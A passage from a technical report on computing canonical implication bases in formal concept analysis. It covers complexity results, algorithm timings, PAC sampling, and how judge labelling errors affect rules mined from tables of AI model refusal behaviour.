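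Test designers also decide what can appear in the table. Pattison and colleagues removed any request that involved forging documents, because a model would have a separate reason to refuse it. They kept only injustices that a reasonable person would recognize immediately. A rule about landlords drawn from their table therefore covers only blatant injustices that don't involve forgery. They also wrote each request so that the model had to either help or decline, whereas real users often ask vaguer questions.

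Support also means something different in a designed set of prompts. Li and colleagues took at least ten prompts from each harm category and limited the number from the most common categories, so high support in their set doesn't show that a situation is common in practice. Support in everyday logs does reflect how often something happens, but harmful requests are rare there and many combinations of attributes never occur, so a rule can hold only because nobody has asked the question that would produce a counterexample.

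Exceptions carry over from tests to everyday use more reliably than rules do, so an analyst with both test data and everyday logs could compute the rules from the logs and use the test prompts to look for exceptions.

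## How large does the basis get, and how long does it take to compute?

An analyst can't tell from the number of records and attributes in a table how many rules its canonical basis will contain. *LinCbO* (Janostik, Konecny and Krajča, 2020) compares algorithms on tables of many sizes. One table with 43,500 records has a canonical basis of 936 rules. Another with 19,020 records has a basis of 654,028 rules, or about 34 per record. No complete list of rules for that table can be shorter.

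### Records are cheap, attributes are not

Extra records add little work because many of them are identical, and identical records can share one row with a count. Fifteen yes/no attributes allow only 32,768 different rows, so even ten million responses would fit in a table that long. Rows that are intersections of other rows, as t5 is of t4 and t8 in the eight-record table, are needed only for counting support. The time to compute each closure grows in proportion to the number of remaining rows.

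An extra attribute, by contrast, doubles the number of sets that could be intents or premises. Homan, Khlystun and colleagues (2025), in *Space efficient implementation of hypergraph dualization in the D-basis algorithm*, measured both effects on a survey of young Slovaks about music, hobbies and habits. They took nested tables of different sizes from the answers and counted the rules their program found for one conclusion, a middling preference between slow and fast songs. These rules belong to the canonical direct basis, which usually has more rules than the canonical basis.

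| Records | 50 attributes | 100 attributes | 200 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7,853 | 239,389 | 9,658,841 |
| 100 | 22,152 | 1,583,314 | 94,737,343 |
| 200 | 74,083 | 12,457,516 | 1,438,284,502 |

Quadrupling the number of records in the smallest table multiplied the number of rules by nine, while quadrupling the number of attributes multiplied it by 1,230. Adding records had a larger effect in a wide table. With 200 attributes, going from 50 to 200 records multiplied the number of rules by 149. This is probably because almost every new respondent had a new combination of answers, which contradicted some short rules and replaced them with several longer ones.

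### A million rules from 60 records

For a long time nobody in the field had a simple example of a small table with an enormous canonical basis. Kuznetsov (2004), in *On the Intractability of Computing the Duquenne-Guigues Base*, supplied one. It has n pairs of attributes and one further attribute, z. The first n records lack z, and each of them also lacks both members of one pair. The other 2n records have z, and each lacks just one member of one pair. With two pairs, the table looks like this:

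| Record | z | a1 | b1 | a2 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | | | | × | × |
| v2 | | × | × | | |
| v3 | × | | × | × | × |
| v4 | × | × | | × | × |
| v5 | × | × | × | | × |
| v6 | × | × | × | × | |

Every record that has at least one attribute from each pair also has z. Choosing one attribute from every pair therefore implies z, while a choice that leaves out a pair implies no further attributes. With n pairs, there are 2ⁿ full choices, and each is a pseudo-intent that adds a rule to the basis. Two pairs give four rules, and 20 pairs give 1,048,576 rules from a table with only 60 records and 41 attributes.

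Each of these rules has a support of 20 records, a third of the table, so they are not artifacts of sparse data. The basis is long because implications cannot express "or". In English, one sentence could say that z is present whenever every pair has at least one member present. Although more attributes usually mean more rules, adding a column for "a1 or b1" and one for each of the other pairs shrinks the basis from over a million rules to 42.

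### Millions of intents and no rules

The opposite extreme is a table with n records and n attributes in which record 1 lacks only attribute 1, record 2 lacks only attribute 2, and so on. Intersecting rows can remove any combination of attributes, so all 2ⁿ attribute sets are intents. The table has no implications beyond trivial ones such as H → H, so its canonical basis is empty.

An algorithm that visits every intent can take a long time even when the basis is empty. Janostik and colleagues ran their program on this table with 18 attributes, and it took 0.15 seconds to visit 262,144 intents and return an empty list. Each further attribute doubles the work, so at the same speed a table with 50 attributes would take about 20 years.

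A program can recognize this case in advance with one pass over the table. Kuznetsov points out that a basis is empty only if, for every attribute, some record lacks only that attribute. Distel, in *Hardness of Enumerating Pseudo-Intents in the Lectic Order*, describes a similar table whose basis is not empty. Its rows are all the sets that lack exactly two of the n attributes. With 20 attributes, the table has 190 records and a basis of 20 rules, each with 19 attributes in its premise. Next Closure would visit more than a million intents to find these rules.

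### Random tables

Extreme tables are a poor guide to ordinary ones, so Kahn and Bazin studied tables whose cells are filled independently at random. They assumed that the number of records grows no faster than some power of the number of attributes. The average size of the canonical direct basis, and therefore of the canonical basis, is then at most quasi-polynomial. It grows no faster than the number of attributes raised to an exponent that rises with the logarithm of the number of records. Such a bound eventually exceeds any polynomial but stays far below exponential growth.

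The bound depends on how common the attributes are. It is polynomial if nearly all of them occur in almost every record, but exponential in the number of rare attributes if a fixed share of them is rare. Most labels for model behavior are probably rare, so the polynomial bound probably doesn't apply to behavioral tables.

Random tables are also a poor model of real ones, where labels depend on each other. Kahn and Bazin mention that the number of pseudo-intents in random tables tends to correlate with the number of intents. In real data, this link can be loose. Of the tables that Janostik and colleagues used, one has 38 million intents and 936 rules, while another has 1.4 million intents and 654,028 rules.

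### What an algorithm cannot do

A basis can be exponentially long, so no algorithm can always write it out in time polynomial in the size of the table. A fairer standard is output-polynomial time, which allows more time when the basis is longer. Whether any algorithm meets this standard for the canonical basis was an open question until 2026, and earlier results ruled out one approach after another.

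Kuznetsov showed in 2004 that even counting the pseudo-intents is at least as hard as counting the minimal vertex covers of a network, which are the sets of points that touch every line but would miss one if any point were removed. So there is no known quick way to find out how long a basis will be before computing it.

Deciding whether a given set is a pseudo-intent is also hard. The problem is coNP-complete, according to Kuznetsov's lecture text. A yes/no problem is in coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether a logical formula is impossible to satisfy. If the answer is no, an assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula proves it. A coNP problem is complete if every other problem in coNP translates into it, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Such a method would also imply P = NP, which most computer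 scientists believe is false.

In attribute exploration, the expert has to wait while the program looks for the next pseudo-intent, so the delay between one and the next matters as much as the total time. Distel proved that no algorithm can list pseudo-intents in lectic order with polynomial delay unless P = NP. The lecture text adds the same result for the reverse order. These results left open whether an algorithm could be fast if it could list pseudo-intents in any order.

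### Babin's theorem

In July 2026, *Completeness of Canonical Closure Representations Is coNP-Complete* (Babin, 2026) answered the remaining question by proving that no output-polynomial algorithm computes the canonical basis unless P = NP. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro produced the main proof, and Babin checked it. The theorem also settles versions of the problem in logic and database theory that had been open for about 30 years.

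The core of the proof is about checking a list of rules rather than computing one. Given a table and a list of rules that hold in it, the problem is to decide whether every other rule that holds in the table follows from the list. Babin proved that this problem is coNP-complete, even when no premise has more than three attributes and the rules never form a cycle.

The proof translates an arbitrary logical formula into such a table and list. The formula consists of brackets with at most three parts each, such as "(a or not b) and (b or c)", and the question is whether it is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false to the letters makes every bracket true. This problem, 3-UNSAT, is known to be coNP-complete. The translation works as follows:

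1. Each letter gets two attributes, one for "true" and one for "false".
2. Each bracket gets a chain of rules. The values that make the bracket false start the chain. For "(a or not b)", these are "a is false" and "b is true". The chain then goes through the letters one by one, advances a step if the letter has a value, and ends in a special attribute, x.
3. The table has one row without x for each letter, and in that row the letter has neither value. All other rows have x, and they are chosen so that a missing rule can only be one that leads to x.

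The list of rules is complete exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every full assignment makes some bracket false, and that bracket's chain leads from the assignment to x, so the list is complete. If some full assignment satisfies the formula, it starts no chain, so the listed rules do not lead from it to x. But every row without x leaves some letter without a value, so this assignment does imply x in the table, and that valid rule is missing from the list.

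A fast, output-polynomial algorithm for computing the basis would also give us a fast way to check whether a list of rules is complete, which is a coNP-complete problem. We could run the algorithm on the table for as long as it would need if the list were complete. If it did not finish, the true basis would have to be longer than the list, so the list would be incomplete. If it did finish, a closure test would quickly show whether all the rules it produced follow from the list.

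### What the theorem leaves open

Babin's theorem concerns the worst case, and real tables aren't built to encode difficult logical formulas. The theorem doesn't rule out computing the basis quickly for most real tables, or using methods that only approximate it.

Some special cases remain easy. *Translating between the representations of an acyclic convex geometry of bounded degree* (2025) covers rules that form no cycles and in which each attribute appears only a limited number of times. Babin notes that the efficient algorithms for this case still work, because the rules in the proof reuse some attributes very often.

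The prospects are also better for computing the canonical direct basis. Its premises come from finding minimal hypergraph transversals, a problem that Babin's theorem does not settle. The best known algorithms for this problem take somewhat more than polynomial time in the combined size of the input and output, but far less than exponential time. An analyst who can accept a longer list may therefore get it with less computation per rule. According to Kuznetsov's lecture text, an efficient algorithm from database theory can reduce the direct basis to the canonical one, but this helps only if the direct basis is short enough to compute.

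### Timings on real tables

Janostik and colleagues' LinCbO algorithm goes through intents and pseudo-intents in the same order as Next Closure but does less work on each. It computes closures with LinClosure, but when the search moves from one set to a larger one, it continues from the existing counts of missing premise attributes instead of starting again. It also stops computing a closure as soon as an attribute appears that would cause the closure to be rejected. On a table of credit applications with 139 attributes, reusing the counts cut the running time from 6.6 hours to 8.5 minutes.

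The table below gives some of the results from a server with 64 GB of memory. Most of the original data were numerical, so the number of attributes depends on how finely the team divided each measurement.

| Data | Records | Attributes | Intents | Rules | LinCbO | Next Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 18 | 10,644 | 849 | 0.02 s | 0.06 s |
| Credit applications | 653 | 55 | 29,697 | 2,162 | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
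| Shuttle, nominal scale | 43,500 | 97 | 2,931 | 810 | 0.4 s | 1.1 s |
| Telescope, 10 ranges | 19,020 | 102 | 583,386 | 154,090 | 3.4 min | 25 min |
| Telescope, 20 ranges | 19,020 | 202 | 1,376,212 | 654,028 | 74 min | 9.1 h |
| Metabolic reactions | 65,554 | 144 | 13,262,627 | 42,992 | 32 min | 2.1 h |
| Shuttle, interval scale | 43,500 | 178 | 38,199,148 | 936 | 4.4 h | 5.0 h |

The two shuttle tables hold the same measurements. With a nominal scale, each record has one cross per measurement, and computing the basis takes less than half a second. With an interval scale, each record has many crosses, and computing a basis of similar length takes more than four hours. The choice of scale can therefore affect the running time far more than the choice of algorithm.

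The main alternative to LinCbO is the attribute-incremental method, which starts with one column and updates the basis each time it adds another. It was slightly faster on a few tables, such as the one with 139 attributes, where it took 6.7 minutes. But it ran out of memory on three other tables, including the metabolic reactions and the shuttle data with an interval scale.

Parallel computing can also help. Whether a set is a pseudo-intent depends only on smaller sets, so several processors can check sets of the same size at the same time. The NextClosures algorithm does this, but it still has to visit every intent.

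LinCbO has improved since 2020. Janostik, Konecny and Krajča (2021), in *Pruning Techniques in LinCbO for Computation of the Duquenne-Guigues Basis*, report a significant gain from skipping unnecessary closures. Early tests had put the gain at about 20%. The group's website, *FCA tools, algorithms and datasets*, also offers a version of LinCbO for tables whose cells hold degrees instead of yes or no.

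The widest table in these tests has 202 attributes. Some of the Wikidata tables have several times as many rows as any of these, but far fewer attributes.

### A rough guide for behavioral data

The figures below are estimates, based on these results, for a table of labeled model responses. A table with unusual structure could fall well outside them.

| Attributes | Rules in the canonical basis | Time for an exact computation |
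|---|---|---|
| 15 | Dozens to about a thousand | Less than a second, or a few seconds at worst |
| 50 | Hundreds to several thousand | Seconds to minutes, but far longer if most records have dozens of labels |
| 500 | Hundreds of thousands to many millions | Probably out of reach without limits on the rules |

The estimate for 15 attributes is the safest, because there are at most 32,768 sets to visit. Parikh's 17 manner codes are almost as easy. The estimate for 50 attributes comes from the 11 tables in the LinCbO tests that have 42 to 58 attributes. Their bases had 119 to 5,202 rules, and none took longer than three minutes to compute. With this many attributes, reviewing the rules becomes the bottleneck, since few reviewers would read thousands of them.

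The number of labels per record matters as much as the number of columns. Apart from the full set of attributes, every intent is a subset of some row's labels, and a row with k labels has 2ᵏ subsets. If there are 10,000 different rows with at most ten labels each, the table can't have more than about ten million intents, however many columns it has. The limit is much lower for the proposed table of Blind Refusal data. An intent there can include at most one value of each of the five variables, so there are at most 27,361 intents, and a program should finish in seconds despite the 47 columns.

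A low number of intents doesn't guarantee a short basis, though. Suppose a table has 500 attributes and 10,000 records with ten attributes each. There are 20.7 million combinations of three attributes, but the records can contain at most 1.2 million of them. The basis has to rule out the others, which could take millions of rules with zero support.

### Limiting the rules

The usual solution is to compute only part of the basis. The analyst can set a minimum support, for example ten records. Adding attributes to a set never raises its support, so once a set falls below the minimum, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. Even a minimum of one record removes all rules about combinations that never occur, and a higher minimum gives some protection against labeling errors.

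Every valid rule that meets the minimum support can still be derived from the rules that remain. To derive the consequences of a premise X, we need only rules whose premises lie inside X″. Every record with X also has all of X″, so these rules have at least as much support as X. In the eight-record table, a minimum of two leaves R → A, H → RA and M → W, and every other valid rule with a support of at least two follows from these three.

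The limit on support saves time only if the program applies it during the search. Homan and colleagues' program checks each rule's support after finding the rule, so for the largest survey table it still had to list all 1.44 billion rules for a single conclusion. The original version needed 357 GiB of memory to store them, and a new version that discards each rule after counting it still ran for more than two hours.

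A limit on the length of premises can remove rules that a minimum support would keep. In Kuznetsov's table with 20 pairs, every rule covers a third of the records, but every premise has 20 attributes, so a maximum of three would remove every rule. With 500 attributes, there are about 21 million premises of up to three attributes, few enough for a program to check one by one. The maximum should apply to the shortest version of each premise, not to the pseudo-intent. With this limit, the list no longer covers exceptions and special cases that take four or more conditions to describe.

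An analyst can also work with about a dozen columns at a time, as the Amsterdam police team did. Any rule found this way also holds in the full table, because the records are the same. But the analyst will miss rules that connect columns from different groups.

In the applications with the most attributes, people no longer read the rules. Homan and colleagues describe a stomach cancer study with about 500 attributes, mostly gene activity, that produced too many rules for anyone to analyze directly, so the researchers ranked the attributes instead. For each rule that implies the outcome, they divided the rule's support by the number of attributes in its premise and added the result to the score of each of those attributes. They computed a second score in the same way from the rules that imply the absence of the outcome, then divided the first score by one plus the second. An attribute ranks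 high if it often helps to imply the outcome and seldom helps to imply its absence.

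## Can sampling replace the exact basis?

A minimum support and a maximum premise length both shorten the basis by leaving out rules of a known kind. With sampling, a program instead saves time by testing its list of rules on randomly chosen sets of attributes, stopping after enough tests in a row find no mistake. The result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) basis, which with high probability differs only slightly from the exact basis. How useful this basis is depends heavily on which sets the program samples.

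### Learning rules from queries

The method comes from learning theory. Angluin, Frazier and Pitt (1992), in *Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses*, studied how a program can learn a hidden set of Horn rules by asking two kinds of questions. In the language of formal concept analysis, they are:

- **Membership query:** Is this set of attributes an intent?
- **Equivalence query:** Do these rules allow exactly the intents? If not, the answer comes with a counterexample, which is either an intent that the rules forbid or a set that they allow although it isn't an intent.

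Their algorithm, HORN1, keeps an ordered list of rules, which is empty at first. It repeats the following steps:

1. Make an equivalence query with the current list. If the answer is yes, stop. Otherwise, take the counterexample C.
2. If C is an intent, find every rule that C breaks and remove from its conclusion the attributes that C lacks.
3. If C is not an intent, intersect it with each premise in turn. At the first premise where the intersection is smaller than the premise and a membership query shows that it is not an intent, replace the premise with the intersection. The attributes that leave the premise move to the conclusion.
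4. If step 3 finds no such premise, add a new rule with premise C and all other attributes as its conclusion.

Here is a possible run on the eight-record table:

| Round | Counterexample | Intent? | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RW | no | add RW → HMA |
| 2 | HR | no | shorten RW to R, giving R → HMAW |
| 3 | RA | yes | cut the conclusion, giving R → A |
| 4 | HRAW | no | add HRAW → M |
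| 5 | MRAW | no | shorten HRAW to RAW, giving RAW → HM |
| 6 | M | no | add M → HRAW |
| 7 | MW | yes | cut the conclusion, giving M → W |
| 8 | H | no | add H → MRAW |
| 9 | HRA | yes | cut the conclusion, giving H → RA |
| 10 | AMW | no | add AMW → HR |

The eleventh equivalence query returns yes. In round 2, the algorithm shortens the premise of a valid rule, which makes the rule false, and then corrects it using the next counterexample. Shortening premises this way keeps the list of rules small. Angluin and colleagues show that a program that only added a new rule for every forbidden set could end up with exponentially many rules, all correct but too narrow.

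The five rules at the end are the canonical basis. Arias and Balcázar (2011) proved in *Construction and learnability of canonical Horn formulas* that HORN1 ends with this basis whatever counterexamples it receives. At every equivalence query, each premise on the list satisfies all the other rules, and each conclusion contains everything that follows from its premise. The canonical basis is the only list that has both properties and allows exactly the intents.

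For a basis of m rules over n attributes, HORN1 needs at most 2nm + 1 equivalence queries and nm² membership queries. In the example, these limits are 51 equivalence queries and 125 membership queries, and the run above used 11 and 10. Unlike Next Closure, HORN1 doesn't have to visit every intent.

### Random sets in place of the equivalence query

Given the table, a program can easily answer a membership query by computing the closure of the set and checking whether the closure is larger than the set. An equivalence query is much harder because it includes checking whether a list of rules is complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for that.

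*Queries and Concept Learning*, a 1988 paper by Angluin, shows how to replace the equivalence query with random sampling. The program draws random sets of attributes and checks each one against both the list and the table. If the two disagree about a set, that set is the counterexample. If they agree on every set drawn, the program stops and returns the list. Borchmann and colleagues restated this method in terms of formal concept analysis in their 2017 paper.

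They measure the error by the Horn-distance, the share of all attribute sets on which the list and the table disagree:

distance = (number of sets that obey the rules or are intents, but not both) / 2ⁿ

Suppose the list for the eight-record table has only R → A, H → RA and M → W. Of the 32 possible attribute sets, twelve obey these rules, including all eight intents. The other four are not intents, so the distance is 4/32, or 0.125.

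The user chooses two numbers, ε for the largest acceptable distance and δ for the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The guarantee is that the distance is greater than ε with probability less than δ. To achieve this, the program draws

(1/ε)(i − log₂ δ), rounded up,

random sets in place of the i-th equivalence query. With ε = δ = 0.01, that means 765 sets for the first query and 10,665 for the hundredth.

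The formula follows from a short calculation. If the distance is greater than ε, each random set is a counterexample with probability greater than ε. The chance that none of the ℓ sets is a counterexample is therefore less than (1 − ε)^ℓ, and the formula makes ℓ large enough to keep this below δ/2ⁱ. Over all the queries, the risks add up to less than δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which is δ. The running time is polynomial in the number of attributes, the number of rules in the exact basis, 1/ε and 1/δ.

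In *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*, Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020) reduce the number of samples by dividing the risk differently. They allow the i-th query a risk of δ/(i(i + 1)), which also adds up to δ over all queries. The number of samples per query grows only with the logarithm of i. With the same ε and δ, the first query takes 528 sets and the hundredth takes 1,376.

### Tests on small tables

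Borchmann and colleagues compared PAC bases with exact ones on 2,835 tables from BibSonomy, a website for sharing bookmarks and references. Each table has 12 attributes, and the canonical bases have between one and 189 rules. The average distance was always below ε, usually well below. Precision (the share of rules in the PAC basis that are valid) and recall (the share of rules in the canonical basis that follow from the PAC basis) were both close to 1 for small ε and fell quickly as ε grew. Changing δ made little difference.

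They also generated random tables with ten attributes and kept the 3,939 whose canonical bases had at least ten rules. At ε = 0.01, precision and recall both averaged 0.999.

These tests show that the method works as intended, but not that it saves time. Ten attributes have only 1,024 possible sets. A program that has found ten rules is on at least its eleventh query, which draws at least 1,100 sets at this ε, so checking every set once would have taken less work. The 2017 paper reports no running times.

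In a smaller example, the table lists 13 Star Alliance airlines and the nine regions they flew to before 2002, and its canonical basis has 13 rules. With ε = δ = 0.1, one run got all but one rule right. The wrong rule was that any airline flying to a certain seven regions flies to all nine. Borchmann and colleagues consider the result a good approximation and credit the wrong rule with very high confidence. But only Lufthansa flies to all seven regions, and it doesn't fly to the Caribbean, so the rule is false for the only airline it covers.

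With ε = 0.5, a run returned five rules at a distance of only about 0.11. One was that every airline flying to both Europe and Asia Pacific flies to all nine regions. Ten of the 13 airlines fly to both, but none flies to all nine. The paper concludes that this basis can hardly be considered usable.

### Why a small distance can hide large errors

The Horn-distance gives every set of attributes the same weight, whether or not it ever occurs. Real records cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations, so a list can be wrong about many of those records and still have a small distance.

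Yarullin and Obiedkov give an example with a table of eight living things and nine attributes. Their PAC basis disagrees with the table on only four of the 512 attribute sets, a distance of 0.008, but two of those four are the rows for the dog and the bean. The basis implies that anything that suckles its young has every other attribute, including living in water and needing chlorophyll, so a reader who trusted it would conclude that the table contains no mammals.

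The problem gets worse with more columns, especially when many of them are mutually exclusive. The proposed table of Blind Refusal data has 47 columns and at most 27,361 intents, out of about 140 trillion possible sets. A list containing only the false rule that every response has all 47 labels would be within a distance of two in ten billion. A random set of these columns would contain about nine of the 18 model configurations, although each response comes from only one. Nearly every counterexample would therefore show that two configurations exclude each other, which the analyst already knows.

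Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, encountered this problem in a table of 101 zoo animals. The table's canonical basis has 141 rules. One run with ε = 0.01 returned 24 rules, and six were false, including the rules that every animal with six legs is hairy and venomous and that every feathered animal that breathes is the size of a cat.

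Yet this list's measured precision was 1.00. The 2018 paper defines precision as the share of random attribute sets for which the list adds only correct attributes. Most random sets contain incompatible attributes, such as two different numbers of legs. No animal has all the attributes in such a set, so the set formally implies every attribute, and any attribute the list adds counts as correct.

### Sampling combinations that occur

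One way to make the guarantee more meaningful is to draw the sets from a non-uniform distribution. Borchmann and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds for any distribution, with the same number of samples. The distance then becomes the probability of drawing a set on which the list and the table disagree. However, the analyst has to choose a distribution and be able to sample from it, and the guarantee covers errors only in proportion to how often that distribution produces them.

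Drawing complete records from the log doesn't work, because every record is an intent and so can never reveal a missing rule. The program would start with an empty list of rules, find no counterexample and return the empty list.

The program in Bansal, Kailasam and Obiedkov's *Approximate Computation of Exact Association Rules* instead picks a record with probability proportional to 2ᵏ, where k is the record's number of attributes, and then picks a random subset of those attributes. This produces each set with probability proportional to its support, so combinations that never occur are never drawn. Records with many attributes have a large influence, though. In the eight-record table, the program would pick t2, the only record with all five attributes, 56% of the time.

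The other way is to use a stricter measure of error. The 2018 paper uses the strong version of the distance, which is the share of sets whose closure under the list differs from their closure in the table. In the eight-record table, the absurd rule that every record has every attribute has an ordinary distance of 0.22 and a strong distance of 0.375. But the stricter measure doesn't solve the problem of impossible combinations. In the Blind Refusal table, almost every random set implies all 47 labels anyway, so the absurd rule would still pass. The strong measure is therefore best combined with sampling by frequency.

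The strong version also takes more computation. For each random set X, the program computes its closure Y under the current list, checks whether X → Y is valid, and then checks whether Y is an intent. The strong version also tends to find more rules, and each one adds work. On census data with 122 attributes, sampling by frequency took Bansal and colleagues five seconds with the ordinary measure and 24 minutes with the strong one. But the strong version found 20,882 rules, compared with 1,210 for the ordinary one.

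### Larger tables

Bansal and colleagues also changed the algorithm so that it never returns a false rule. Whenever it adds or shortens a premise, it computes the conclusion from the table. It can therefore err only by missing rules, which is a considerable advantage for a reviewer.

They compared this algorithm with LinCbO, the fast exact algorithm, using the strong measure, ε = 0.1 and a mixture of uniform and frequency-based sampling. The quality score below covers only subsets of the most common quarter of the attributes. It is the number of these subsets that are intents divided by the number that the rules allow, so 1 is perfect.

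| Data | Cells with a cross | Rules in the canonical basis | Rules found | Quality | Sampling, one thread | LinCbO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 8% | 71,787 | 19,111 | 0.02 | 8.2 h | 3 min |
| Shuttle, nominal scale | 10% | 810 | 201 | 0.06 | 3.3 s | 0.4 s |
| Mushrooms | 19% | 2,323 | 593 | 0.15 | 26 s | 11 s |
| Connect Four | 38% | 86,583 | 10,730 | 1.00 | 1.7 h | 5.4 h |
| Shuttle, interval scale | 46% | 936 | 430 | 0.54 | 43 s | 4.6 h |
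| Chess | 49% | 73,162 | 6,542 | 0.98 | 33 min | 65 h |

Sampling did well on the dense tables at the bottom, which have far more intents than rules. In the chess data, fewer than a tenth of the rules were enough to describe the common attributes almost perfectly. On the sparse tables at the top, sampling was slower than the exact computation and much less complete.

Tables of model behavior are more likely to resemble the sparse ones. In the Blind Refusal table, 11% of the cells would have a cross, about the same as in the shuttle data with a nominal scale. Sampling would be worth trying if a judge assigned dozens of labels to each response, or if an analyst used interval scales for many measurements.

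Sampling by frequency doesn't guarantee that the rules have much support either. When Bansal and colleagues used it alone, half of the rules for the mushroom data covered at least 8% of the records, but the median rule for the census data covered only about four of the 48,842 people. Setting a minimum support is a more reliable way to keep rules with so little support out of a summary.

### Sampling with an expert

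So far, the program has had the whole table, but in attribute exploration it has to learn about a larger domain from an expert. HORN1's original queries don't suit this because an equivalence query may require the expert to describe a combination of attributes that never occurs, which is harder than finding an example of one that does.

The expert would also judge which combinations occur as records, and implications can't always express that. Without t5, the eight-record table has no record with an apology alone, although A is still an intent. An expert who knows the records would call this combination impossible, but implications can't rule it out. The program can learn only the Horn envelope of the domain, which is the tightest set of Horn rules that all its records obey.

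The 2018 paper solves both problems by using the same queries as attribute exploration. The program tests whether a set X is an intent by querying the rule X → a for each attribute a outside X. If none of these rules holds, X is an intent. Random sets again replace the equivalence queries. Borchmann and colleagues prove that this version of attribute exploration runs in polynomial time with either measure of distance.

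In practice, sampling can take millions of queries. On the zoo data, the program made 59,852 queries at ε = 0.01 and more than 53 million at ε = 0.0001, where its list had 95 rules out of a possible 141. Yarullin and Obiedkov used a simpler zoo table with only the yes/no columns, whose basis has 58 rules. Ordinary attribute exploration found that exact basis with 101 queries, while the best sampling version needed 19,905 at ε = 0.01 and 1,792 at ε = 0.1.

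If each query about a language model took 300 test cases, 19,905 queries would require up to six million responses. The number is high partly because these programs, unlike attribute exploration, didn't save and reuse earlier counterexamples. Yarullin and Obiedkov suggest adding this feature.

Sampling can require fewer queries than attribute exploration when a domain has few rules but needs a great many counterexamples. For an artificial table with 36 attributes and six rules, attribute exploration made 46,674 queries, while the best sampling version made about 1,900.

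The choice of distribution matters here too. *PAC Learning of Concept Inclusions for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (Obiedkov and Sertkaya, 2025) uses a similar method to learn rules that fill gaps in a database, such as "everything in category B also belongs to category C". The expert could be a person, a dataset or a language model, but in the paper's test it was a program that knew the correct rules.

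One of the databases describes 112,320 individuals with 58 categories. On its own, it gave only 10% of the correct answers about which individuals belong to which categories. The program then built queries from random subsets of the known categories of randomly chosen individuals. At ε = 0.01, it learned roughly 25 rules, which raised the share to 99%. Uniform sampling with the same measure of error brought hardly any improvement.

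This scheme gives each individual the same chance of selection, however many categories it belongs to. It would suit behavioral records, since a response with many labels would no longer dominate the sample as t2 does. An analyst could also give more weight to the kinds of requests that matter most, so that the program checks those requests most thoroughly for mistakes.

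## What do labeling errors and inconsistent behavior do to the rules?

Suppose the judge overlooks the apology in t1, so that the first row of the eight-record table reads HR instead of HRA. The other 39 cells are correct. This is what happens to the canonical basis:

| Correct table | Table with one missed apology |
|---|---|
| R → A | |
| H → RA | H → R |
| M → W | M → W |
| AMW → HR | AMW → HR |
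| RAW → HM | RW → HMA |
| | HRA → MW |

The rule that every refusal includes an apology is gone, and the rule about harmful requests no longer mentions apologies. A false rule, HRA → MW, has also appeared. It means that whenever the model refuses a harmful request with an apology, the request is medical and the response has a warning. Only t2 supports this rule. In the correct table, t1 was a counterexample, but it no longer meets the premise. The number of intents rises from eight to nine because R and HR are now intents and HRA no longer is.

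A missed label breaks rules that have the label in their conclusion and hides counterexamples to rules that have it in their premise. A wrongly added label does the reverse. For example, if the judge had marked t1 as a medical request, M → W would fail, because t1 has no warning.

The false rules are the easier problem. Kuznetsov and Revenko (2014) point out in *Interactive Error Correction in Implicative Theories* that false rules tend to disappear as more records come in, but a true rule broken by an error stays broken however much correct data follows. A thousand correctly labeled refusals would not restore R → A. Narrower rules such as RW → A and MR → A remain, because the mislabeled record has neither a warning nor a medical request. In a large table, one general rule can break into many narrow ones that happen to avoid the errors.

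### Well-supported rules disappear first

Suppose a rule is true, has a support of s records and has one label in its conclusion. If the judge misses that label in each record independently with probability e, the rule stays exact with probability

(1 − e)^s

With an error rate of 1%, a rule has a 90% chance of surviving if ten records support it, a 37% chance with 100 records, and about a 0.004% chance with 1,000. Exact bases of large, noisy tables therefore favor rare patterns, but a reviewer with one page needs the common ones.

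Errors in the premise can be even worse. Suppose a table has 10,000 responses that neither refuse nor apologize, and the judge wrongly marks one in a thousand of them, on average, as a refusal. Each mislabeled response is an exception to R → A, so the rule has less than a 0.01% chance of surviving, however few true refusals there are. Rules with long premises are safer, because few records are one wrong label away from satisfying them. This is another reason a noisy basis fills up with narrow rules.

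The formula assumes independent errors. A real judge is more likely to repeat the same mistake, such as never counting "I'm afraid I can't" as an apology. This kind of error leaves some rules unchanged but is certain to break others.

### Rules that hold by chance

Exact rules also arise by chance when a premise matches only a few records. If 90% of all responses include a warning, five responses chosen at random will all include one 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If 1,000 premises each match five records, about 590 of them will imply a warning by chance.

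With an error rate of 1%, such an accidental rule about five records is more likely to appear in the basis than a true rule about 100 records. Raising the minimum support to 50 records would reduce the chance of an accidental rule to about 0.5% per premise. But it would also limit the basis to rules about at least 50 records, and labeling errors are likely to break exact rules that cover so many.

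### How often judges are wrong

Li and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.5, against labels that two people had agreed on for 100 responses. The judge correctly identified whether the model had complied in 95 of the 100. For the 77 responses that did not comply, accuracy varied widely between labels. The last two columns of the table below give, for each label, the chance that a true rule with that label as its conclusion would survive if the judge missed the label at its overall error rate.

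| Label | Accuracy | Survival, 10 records | Survival, 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 98.7% | 88% | 27% |
| Apology | 97.4% | 77% | 7% |
| Presents the request as wrong | 90.9% | 39% | 0.007% |
| Provides a safer alternative | 83.1% | 16% | below 0.001% |
| Suggests a morally better course | 80.5% | 11% | below 0.001% |

These accuracies are good enough for comparing rates between models, which is what the study used the labels for, but even the best of them is a problem for exact rules. They are also rough estimates. The apology labels had two errors in 77 responses, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%.

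A judge can also have high accuracy while missing a rare label. If five responses in 100 have some feature and the judge never detects it, its accuracy is 95% but its miss rate is 100%. Cohen's kappa helps detect this by correcting for chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For responses that explain themselves before refusing, the judge had an accuracy of 96.1% but a kappa of only 0.55. For hedging, its accuracy was 100%, but no response in the sample contained a hedge, so this doesn't show whether the judge would recognize one.

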